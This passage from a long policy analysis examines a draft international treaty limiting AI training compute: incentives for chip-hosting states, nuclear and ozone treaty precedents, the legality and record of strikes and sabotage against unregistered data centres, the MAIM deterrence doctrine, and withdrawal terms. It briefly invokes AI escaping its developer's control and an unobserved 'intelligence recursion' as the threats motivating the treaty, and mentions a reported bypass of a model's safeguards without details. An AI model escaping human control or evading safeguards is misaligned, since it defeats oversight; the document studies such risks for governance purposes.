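| Join, with failed chips replaced | 100,000 | $263 million |
| Join, with the full expansion | 400,000 | $1.05 billion |

Compliance costs would have to be very large to outweigh these differences, but the differences grow slowly. After one year, staying out costs the host only about $26 million in annual income, so a government that expects the agreement to collapse soon loses little by waiting. The expansion is also uncertain, because a limit on training reduces demand for chips and the Executive Council may cap production.

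A host might hope to earn more by staying outside the agreement as a "compute haven", Belfield's term, modelled on "tax haven". With 59,000 chips left after five years, it would have to earn $0.51 per chip-hour to match its income from joining and receiving replacement chips, and about $2 to match its income from joining with the full expansion. Customers with projects the agreement forbids might pay those prices. But the American owner would break American law by serving them, so the host would first have to seize the machines, after which few foreign companies would build there again.

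The larger drawback for the host is loss of control. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to admit up to 20 challenge inspections a year, each within 24 hours, though it could reject individual inspectors. Washington and Beijing would receive everything the inspectors reported to the technical body. If the host later withdrew, it would have to give up every covered cluster on its territory.

| | State with few chips | Host of large foreign-owned clusters |
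|---|---|---|
| Gains | Can buy chips instead of renting them | Replacement chips and a chance to expand |
| Pays | An agency, inspections at home, moving small clusters | The same, though the clusters' owner may bear part of the cost |
| Gives up | Freedom to train medium-sized models without permission | The power to refuse inspectors and to offer unmonitored computing |
| Can have without joining | Rented chips in member states | Chips already installed, until they fail |
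| Terms that could change its decision | Paid compliance costs, guaranteed cluster time | A written chip allowance, lighter checks on sensitive government sites, compensation for tighter limits |

The draft already permits lighter checks. Sensitive sites may have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues warn that other members may consider such differences unfair.

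### The nuclear bargain

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a deal in which a few states keep nuclear weapons and the others receive civilian nuclear power as compensation. Article IV of the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but sets no amount and creates no fund.

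Most parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never built a nuclear power station. Only about 30 countries have one, and two of these, India and Pakistan, are outside the treaty. Most developing countries have instead received technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency, mainly in medicine, farming and water management. The agency's technical cooperation programme reaches about 150 countries and territories. In the early 2020s, the target for the programme's main fund was around €90 million a year, or about €600,000 per country, and contributions were voluntary.

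The United Arab Emirates got much more. It now has four South Korean reactors, the first of which began supplying electricity in 2020. To get American cooperation, the Emirates promised in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, although many governments believe Article IV protects both activities. A state can benefit from such a bargain if it has money and accepts conditions beyond those in the treaty.

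Developing countries have long complained that the help is too small and too unpredictable. They also object that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which most of them don't belong, restricts the exchange that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises. When the group opened nuclear trade in 2008 to India, which is outside the treaty, some parties asked what they had gained by giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan is also outside the treaty but receives IAEA technical help because it belongs to the agency. An AI agreement that gave outsiders the same cluster time as members would similarly weaken the incentive to join.

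In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, but it never received any enriched uranium from the plant, and it has cited this ever since as a reason to enrich its own. In 2019 the IAEA stocked a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one large reactor. A member state can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons.

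Members of an AI agreement could set up a similar reserve. The chips for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $250 million, at $25,000 each. The cluster could run essential services for a member whose supplier had cut it off, if it were built in a country that both superpowers tolerated.

### The Multilateral Fund

In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries, mainly China and India, joined.

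The Multilateral Fund has since received more than $4 billion. Developing countries ended nearly all their use of CFCs by the 2010 deadline, with small exceptions for products such as asthma inhalers. The money helped, as did cheaper substitutes and the trade rules.

Recipients share control of the money. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee, and a vote passes only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. The protocol also lets a developing country report that it can't comply because it has received too little help, and other parties can't start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider the case. An AI agreement couldn't safely suspend its training limit in this way, but it could postpone a poor member's deadline for moving chips or setting up an agency.

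Recipients still complained that the definition of incremental costs was too narrow and that projects were slow, and some donors paid late. Technology was a particular grievance. Indian companies said a foreign supplier wanted about $25 million for the know-how to make HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs.

The fund's payments didn't remove the need for monitoring either. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had received more from the fund than any other country. They detected the rise by sampling the air, but a hidden training run releases nothing they could sample.

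A fund for AI could cover states' compliance costs, but not everything they might have earned from more advanced AI. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with NVIDIA's stock market value of $4 trillion. These figures measure different things, but the AI industry is still far larger. The Multilateral Fund is therefore a good model for compensating a country with 500 chips, but not one that hopes to build a frontier AI industry.

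### Rules that joiners cannot amend

An ordinary member would have little formal power under the MIRI draft. The United States and China, which make up the Executive Council, could amend the treaty whenever they agreed, and amendments would take effect for everyone without ratification. Other parties could recommend changes, but the Council could ignore them. The Council could also invite selected members to its debates, without a vote.

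A member state that wanted to use 10^23 FLOP to train a model for its own language would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. If the United States and China agreed to loosen the limits for their own projects, no other member could stop them.

The older treaties gave ordinary members more protection. An amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its schedules by a vote that binds all of them, but since 1990 the vote has needed a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries.

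Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China will have the most influence over any AI agreement, whatever its terms, and that a small Council can act quickly. They would let other powerful states negotiate for seats. Ordinary members would each send a representative to the division that defines banned research, and any of them could request a challenge inspection or start a dispute.

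Speed is a good reason to let a small group change technical limits, but the technical body can already change those limits immediately for 30 days. Amendments to the treaty itself are seldom so urgent. Negotiators could keep the fast procedure for technical limits and require a majority of the other parties to approve amendments. The superpowers would give up little by accepting this if they meant to keep the bargain.

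Belfield expects a similar complaint about the Secure Chips Agreement, which could look like an arrogant division of the world into states that are allowed a dangerous technology and states that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, might resent new conditions. Belfield replies that export controls already restrict the world market and that an agreement would at least give excluded states a way back in. This reply is less persuasive when the United States relaxes its controls, because a government can then hope to get chips without accepting safeguards.

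### Access that a supplier can cut

Promised access is worth less if another government can suddenly end it. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The order came three days after the models' release and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), covered even the company's own foreign employees.

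The order came from the Commerce Department, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the weaknesses it revealed minor.

The case is a serious but limited warning for a state that would rely on another country's newest models, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Allies and rivals lost access together, so membership of an agreement would have protected a state only if the agreement explicitly guaranteed access, which the MIRI draft does not do.

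Guaranteed access to the newest models would be hard to negotiate, since every government would want an exception for emergencies and the June order was presented as a matter of national security. Members could more realistically guarantee the previous generation of models and a minimum amount of cluster time. The most dependable benefit in the MIRI draft is a member's right to own chips in its own territory, because those chips keep working when relations turn bad, as long as the Council can't switch them off remotely.

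### A shared project instead of membership

Some governments may build their own frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a project for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI resources but too few to compete alone. Members would pool chips, researchers and data, share the costs, and receive guaranteed access to the resulting models. Because members would have different interests, agreeing to cut anyone off would be harder for them than for a single government.

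The project would be expensive but affordable for a group of countries. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten countries sharing the cost equally would each pay $2.1 billion. According to the proposal, they would still depend on American chips.

Its other assumptions are more optimistic. The proposal counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people born elsewhere who now work in the United States. It also assumes that Europe would have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender for them only in July 2026.

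The MIRI draft agreement would prohibit the training runs that a frontier AI project mainly exists to carry out, because they are hundreds of times larger than its limit. A government therefore couldn't join that agreement and also take part in such a project. It could do both under Belfield's scheme, which regulates large training runs without banning them.

The MIRI draft could still offer part of what these countries want. Its technical body may authorise larger training runs for safe, specific purposes such as medical technology. Members could train such models jointly on one cluster and each keep a copy. This would appeal to a country that mainly wants better hospitals and reliable access to AI, but not to one that wants military AI or influence over frontier AI.

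Governments may also have to choose between rival groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, telling governments they couldn't combine the American-led Pax Silica initiative with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. If the United States took that position, a middle power might risk its place in Pax Silica by joining a shared AI project.

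### Inspection without membership

A state that can't or won't join the agreement can still accept inspections, as Taiwan does at its nuclear facilities. Its government ratified the NPT in 1970 but lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the IAEA then stopped treating it as the government of China. Inspections continued under an arrangement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, even after Beijing joined the agency in 1984.

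Taiwan nevertheless had a secret nuclear weapons programme. It ended in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist told the CIA about it and Washington forced Taiwan to close a research reactor. Inspections without full membership were useful, but stopping the programme took an informant and pressure from a powerful ally.

Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI that would cover routine and challenge inspections. Inspectors could track new chips from Taiwan's factories without China having to recognise Taiwan as a state.

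The arrangement would need a provision, missing from the MIRI draft, that treats an inspected territory as a party for trade purposes. If Taiwan counted as a non-party, Article VI would create a presumption against selling it chipmaking equipment, and TSMC might be unable to replace its lithography machines. Even with this provision, China could veto individual equipment sales, so Taiwan would probably want a standing approval for spare parts and replacements before it let inspectors in.

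Other governments could start with the smaller step of voluntary reporting. Scher and colleagues suggest that, before any treaty, more countries report in a common format how many data centres and large models they have above agreed sizes. Such reports would be easy to falsify without inspections, but they would give intelligence services figures to check.

Members should match the benefits they offer an outside state to the access it allows. A government that only files reports might get technical advice, while one that opens every large cluster to inspectors could receive chips on nearly the same terms as a member. Some states would then never join formally, but a training limit depends less on their membership than on whether inspectors can enter their data centres. Members would still need a separate promise from these states not to host banned research.

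## Coercive action against an unregistered cluster

If the parties believe that a cluster outside the agreement is doing prohibited work and its government won't stop it, they could turn to sanctions, sabotage or force. Such measures have usually delayed nuclear programmes by months or a few years without ending them. They would be most useful against a state with one or two clusters and no nuclear weapons. A military strike on a nuclear-armed state would be too dangerous in almost any circumstances, and a strike on any state would probably be illegal without UN Security Council approval.

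### Article XII, from evidence to review

Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, a party may take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI in violation of the agreement. The party may act alone, without any other party approving the evidence or the action beforehand, so the smallest member formally has the same authority to act as the United States.

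The words "in violation" don't fit non-parties well, because a state cannot violate an agreement it has not joined. Article XII names non-parties, so Scher and colleagues clearly want it to cover them. Negotiators could instead refer to work that would break the agreement if a party did it.

It is harder to prove what a training run is for. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is an attempt to build ASI. Read literally, that includes training an existing model further with slightly more than 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s can finish in about ten weeks. But Protective Actions must also be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a university laboratory.

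Except in emergencies, other measures come first. Article XII's open-ended list includes trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Larger clusters leave less time for these measures. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 19 months on 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is long enough for sanctions and negotiation, but only 58 days on 100,000. With a cluster of the larger size, a party could plausibly call nearly every case an emergency and skip the earlier steps.

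The list doesn't include an offer of inspection, although one might settle many cases. Article X lets the Executive Council ask non-parties for information, but a party doesn't have to wait for the answer before acting.

The permitted actions include cyber operations, interception or seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a gradual escalation from sanctions to cyber operations, then to seizure or disablement, but Article XII doesn't require a party to try sabotage before a strike. If a member's company owns the cluster, its home government can take the milder step of ordering the company to switch the machines off.

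Parties must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use a Protective Action to change a regime, take resources or annex territory. At the start of the action, or as soon as security permits, the acting party must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose and names the activities and assets it targets. The statement must also set conditions for stopping and commit the party to stop when they are met.

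The action must stop if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the holdout verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or the acting party decides that the threat has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action that meets these requirements.

The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring, take away the offender's AI hardware or call for sanctions. This is a weak check on the United States and China, because either can block a finding against itself if the Council decides by consensus, as it does on challenge inspections. In the earlier version the Council had 15 members and took most decisions by majority, so it could have outvoted a superpower.

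Only a party to the agreement can complain that another party has misused Protective Actions. The accused party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A non-party whose data centre was destroyed would have to find a party willing to complain on its behalf.

### Whether the UN Charter allows it

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on Article 51 and adds that the scale and speed of the threat from ASI may require states to act first.

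Lawyers have argued for decades about how early self-defence may begin. On the strictest reading, a state may act only once an attack has started. Many states and scholars accept action against an imminent attack, and usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote afterwards that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the United States claimed a broader right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain, but few governments have endorsed that view. A UN panel accepted action against imminent attacks in 2004 but held that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

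A training run fits none of these readings well. It doesn't aim a weapon at anyone, and its owner may only want a product to sell. The law of self-defence deals with attacks, but the disaster that Scher and colleagues fear most would be an accident in which a system escapes its developer's control. It is also impossible to show that the disaster is imminent, because nobody knows what size of run would produce ASI.

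The best argument for legality is that a threat counts as imminent when the victim has its last chance to act. Some lawyers apply this idea to terrorist plots, where waiting for the attack to begin would make defence impossible. It might cover a hostile state that had announced plans to dominate its neighbours with a nearly finished AI system, but not a state that had only trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a level that many public models exceed.

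Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a bid for total dominance through ASI can count as an act of war, so that sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. This is a forecast about future law, and the closest precedent under current law weighs against the self-defence claim. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

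These rules also apply to sabotage by computer. *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (Gill and Ducheine, 2013) starts from the premise that the law on force applies whatever means a state uses. Wrecking machinery with malicious code is therefore probably a use of force, but using code only to corrupt a training run is harder to classify.

The parties can't make it lawful to bomb a non-party's data centre by agreeing to it among themselves, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter a state's Charter obligations override conflicting obligations in its other treaties. If they did bomb one, the non-party could reasonably claim to be the victim of an armed attack, and it and its allies could then invoke the right of self-defence under Article 51 themselves.

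### What strikes, sabotage and sanctions have achieved

Estimates of how long past measures delayed nuclear programmes vary widely, partly because nobody knows how fast the programmes would otherwise have advanced.

| Case | Direct effect | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli strike on Osirak, 1981 | Destroyed a reactor before it began operating | Disputed | Iraq started a secret enrichment programme, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War |
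| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2009–2010 | Disabled about 1,000 centrifuges | From almost nothing to two years | Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium |
| Israeli and US strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites | From a few months to two years | Iran restricted inspections; the two countries attacked again in February 2026 |
| UN sanctions on Iran from 2006, then the 2015 deal | Damaged the economy but did not stop enrichment | The deal lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year | The United States left the deal in 2018 |

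The strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the clearest warning that a successful attack can backfire. It destroyed the reactor and forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that it also turned an indecisive programme into a determined secret one. An AI developer that lost a large data centre might respond similarly by dividing its remaining chips among sites of about 1,000 H100-equivalents each, which intelligence services may not be able to find.

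Stuxnet was a malicious program, reportedly American and Israeli, that made uranium centrifuges destroy themselves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, estimates that it affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis expects an attack on AI chips to have similar trouble, because operators could cut the power once they noticed it and sites use different hardware. Stuxnet also infected tens of thousands of computers unrelated to enrichment.

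The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program are a useful test because the attackers had overwhelming air power and years of intelligence. A leaked early American assessment put the delay to the program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. After the strikes, inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel were bombing Iran again eight months later.

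Sanctions had the least effect in the short term. Between the first UN sanctions in 2006 and the 2015 deal, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. The sanctions helped bring about an agreement with intrusive inspections, which slowed the programme more measurably than Stuxnet had. But nine years of pressure would be far too slow against a cluster that can finish its work in 19 months.

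Intercepting equipment has sometimes worked without violence. In 2003 the German ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya when its owner, at the request of Western governments, diverted it to Italy. Libya, which was already in talks, gave up its nuclear programme two months later. Chips being shipped to a state outside the agreement could be seized in a similar way, without force if the shipowner cooperated.

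### Data centres under attack in 2026

The war that began in February 2026 provided the first direct evidence of how large commercial data centres withstand attack. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from fire suppression caused more damage (Fortune, 2026).

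Cloud companies normally protect customers' data by spreading it over several sites. That failed because the attacks damaged more than one site at once (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026). At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it gave up on one of its three Emirati zones. It could not recover data that customers had stored only there, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

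A few drones put some large facilities out of use for more than six months. But Amazon had little reason to rebuild in a war zone, and a determined government might recover faster. Customers who had copies of their data elsewhere moved their work to other regions, and the developers of a secret model would surely keep copies of it too.

Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. Their argument is more convincing for a site drawing a gigawatt than for a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which needs about 20 megawatts.

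How much an attack delays a training run depends mainly on how many chips survive. If the run had a time R left, the attack destroys a share f of the chips, and the owner has a recent copy of the model but can't replace the chips, then

delay = R × f / (1 − f)

Take a holdout that is six months into a 19-month run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents:

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if a copy of the model survives | Delay if no copy survives |
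|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7 weeks | 8 months |
| 50% | 13 months | 25 months |
| 90% | 10 years | 15 years |

The last row overstates the delay if training methods keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, the owner could wait, start again on the remaining 1,000 chips and finish about three and a half years after the attack. Without the attack, the owner would have finished 13 months after the same point, so the delay would be about two and a half years. An attack therefore works much better when the holdout can't buy new chips and members aren't publishing better methods.

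The law of armed conflict would restrict such attacks even if the decision to use force were legal. An attacker may target only objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A company's cluster used to train a commercial model would not easily meet that test. Moffet and Travers (2026) argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes, since they found no public sign that the sites supported military AI. They had too little information to judge the US and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

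The bombing of a data centre can't be limited to one customer's servers. The centre may serve hospitals, water systems and banks as well as an army, and the law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article XII's duty to limit harm "subject to mission requirements" is weaker than that and should at least refer to the existing law. A holdout could also exploit the protection of civilians by training its model in the same building that stores its hospitals' records.

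### Sabotage as a deterrent

Members would prefer a threat that they never had to carry out. The best-known proposal for one is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, none would try.

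The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on other assets. Starting with sabotage gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They don't expect such threats to deter terrorists, so they would deny terrorists chips and dangerous models instead.

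Their main red line, which would provoke sabotage if crossed, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Critics doubt that a rival could detect this in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the theory assumes. Abecassis adds that automation increases gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line, and that little time may be left once a recursion begins. The threat of sabotage is meant to make rivals accept inspections, but the threatening state needs those inspections to know when to act.

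Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach ASI. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas a recursion could happen unnoticed inside an office network.

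Critics also question whether sabotage can do enough damage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this slowed development without stopping it. A government that expects to win permanent dominance may accept a delay. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, note that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well proceed.

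Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. They argue that the rival must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and that it reveals its intentions if it hardens its data centres and refuses to talk. An agreement would answer Rehman and colleagues' objection better than MAIM does alone, because a holdout could keep its chips by stopping its prohibited run and joining, but could lose them all if it continued.

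The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack over a misunderstanding. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the danger could grow if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, because only missile threats would be left. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that projects need enough security to keep their models from terrorists, but not so much that rival governments can no longer watch and sabotage the projects.

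Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing towards ASI and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even without announcing a doctrine. But announcing one commits a government to act when it might otherwise have hesitated.

Abecassis suggests drawing the red line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips. This suits an agreement better. Members could warn that they would respond if a state outside the agreement built a cluster above a stated size and refused inspection, which is easier to establish than what the cluster is computing. But they would be threatening states that had not yet done anything dangerous, so the early responses would have to be sanctions rather than force.

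Two RAND proposals take the opposite approach. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own harder to attack, partly by hiding and dispersing them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. A training limit is compatible with mutual restraint but not with hiding and dispersing chips, because inspectors need to find them.

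### Weak and nuclear-armed holdouts

MAIM assumes two superpowers that can each hurt the other. A coalition facing a small holdout has a much easier task, because the holdout may have one cluster, no way to replace its chips and few means of retaliation. An attack that destroyed most of its hardware could set it back by years.

Iran hit data centres in two neighbouring countries even though it had no nuclear weapons and was under heavy attack. If a distant party struck a holdout, the holdout might retaliate against the nearest party. That party would not have chosen the strike, and Article XII doesn't require anyone to consult it. Parties that host large clusters within range of a holdout should insist on a right to be consulted.

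A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why nuclear weapons matter so much. In its nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the enemy does if the strike fails, and I is the fixed cost of attacking. The paper contrasts this with an AGI race, in which the loser has no second strike because the winner dominates every field. That describes the world after the race, but during a training run a nuclear-armed holdout can still retaliate, and it keeps its missiles even if the strike on its data centre succeeds. The damage no longer depends on the strike failing, so the threshold becomes (I + D) / π, where D is now the expected damage from retaliation.

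Suppose, in arbitrary units, that an attack costs 1 and has an even chance of stopping the project. If a weak holdout is expected to do 2 units of damage, stopping the project must be worth at least 6 to justify the attack. If a nuclear-armed holdout is expected to do 100 units of damage, stopping the project must be worth at least 202.

Whether a government would risk war over an unregistered cluster therefore depends largely on its view of ASI. The annotations to the earlier MIRI draft compare a single ASI built outside the treaty with a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that believed this might risk nuclear war to prevent such an ASI, but one that thought ASI was decades away would not. A holdout may well doubt that the members believe their own warnings, and their threats will deter it only if they convince it before any crisis that they do.

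India, which would probably stay out of even a broad agreement, poses the same problem as China because it also has nuclear weapons. With such states, members would have to rely mainly on chip denial, negotiation, reassurance and perhaps covert sabotage. Sabotage would be dangerous if the target mistook it for an attack on its nuclear command systems, so members would need to keep a channel open to explain that they were not attacking those systems.

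### Mistaken evidence and pretexts

In August 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, largely because a soil sample appeared to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. Outside experts later disputed the evidence, and the factory had made much of the country's medicine. A state considering a strike on an unregistered cluster could misjudge what a data centre is used for just as easily.

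Mistakes are especially likely when real violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that non-parties have 200 suspicious sites, two of which are training prohibited models. Analysts correctly identify 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the other sites. They would accuse about 12 sites, only about two of them correctly. If the parties acted on these accusations, they could attack about five innocent sites for each guilty one, even though the evidence sounded reliable.

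Fear of a rival's advantage makes such errors more likely, because a frightened government may treat an ambiguous report as proof. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that other countries may be tempted into preventive conflict if they expect the United States to gain a decisive advantage from AI.

Because any party may act alone, a government could also bomb a regional rival's most valuable data centre and use the risk of superintelligence as an excuse. Article XII prohibits regime change, but that limit may not hold in a large war. The American and Israeli attack of February 2026 followed years of dispute over Iran's nuclear programme and came two days after a round of talks that both sides had agreed to continue. It killed Iran's supreme leader within hours. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, which is strongly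 critical of the war, treats the attack as part of a pattern of escalating violations of international law.

Negotiators could reduce both risks by requiring a few steps before any use of force. The acting party would show its evidence to a panel that included states with no stake in the dispute, and the panel would have a few days to respond. The holdout would get a public offer of inspection with a short deadline. Only the Executive Council could authorise a military strike, except when a training run was demonstrably close to completion. The delay from these steps would matter little for a cluster of 10,000 chips, but rather more for one of 100,000.

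Members should be careful about treating a state's refusal to admit inspectors as evidence that it is hiding a cluster. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, as a precedent for Protective Actions. Iraq had obstructed UN inspectors, and after the bombing it kept them out for almost four years. Many governments took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991.

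## When a party withdraws

A state that leaves an AI agreement can be more dangerous than one that never joined, because it may have far more chips, including some that it could buy only as a member. The MIRI draft requires a state to give up its large clusters before it leaves, but a government that wanted to train a prohibited model would have little reason to comply. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within two months of expelling the inspectors.

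### What a leaving member takes with it

If the United States, China and their close partners all joined the agreement, the United States would hold about 77 percent of the registered computing power, or 25 million H100-equivalents, and China about 11 percent, or 3.5 million. The states outside would have about 2.1 million in total. If either the United States or China then withdrew, the computing power outside the agreement would immediately more than double.

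Smaller members could also become important. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes the American lead in AI clusters as fragile, because power grids, permits and local opposition are slowing construction while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. If a Gulf state joined the agreement, attracted several large sites and then withdrew, it could keep hundreds of thousands of chips that members would not have sold to it if it had never joined.

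A state that withdraws already has its machines connected, powered and staffed, whereas a state that never joined may have to assemble its cluster first. If the United States or China withdrew, it would also know where every other member keeps its chips, because the technical body shares everything it learns with both countries.

When the inspectors leave a withdrawing state, the remaining members know from the registry where its clusters are, how large they are and how the chips are connected. They would have to search for the clusters of a state that never joined. But the registry information soon goes out of date. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which a few lorries could move overnight.

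### The terms of Article XV

The MIRI draft has no end date. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events related to the agreement "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The nuclear test ban treaty of 1963 uses nearly the same words in its exit clause, which is reproduced in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament.

The NPT uses this wording too, but it also requires a state to explain why it is leaving. The state must notify all other parties and the UN Security Council three months ahead and describe the events that it believes threaten it, according to the text quoted in the European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* Article XV, by contrast, requires only a notice to the technical body, without reasons. Negotiators should copy the NPT's requirement, because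 other governments can try to address a stated grievance before the state leaves.

The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, the same as the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, the state must help the technical body and the Executive Council's members certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. Under their supervision, it must either move all its covered chip clusters, and assets such as advanced chipmaking machines, to a place outside its territory under Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable.

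A withdrawing country that had 100,000 H100s would lose $2.5 billion worth of chips, at $25,000 each, and Article XV doesn't mention compensation. Chipmaking countries would lose so much more that their right to withdraw would be mostly theoretical. On a plain reading, South Korea would have to export or destroy the machines Samsung and SK Hynix use to make advanced chips.

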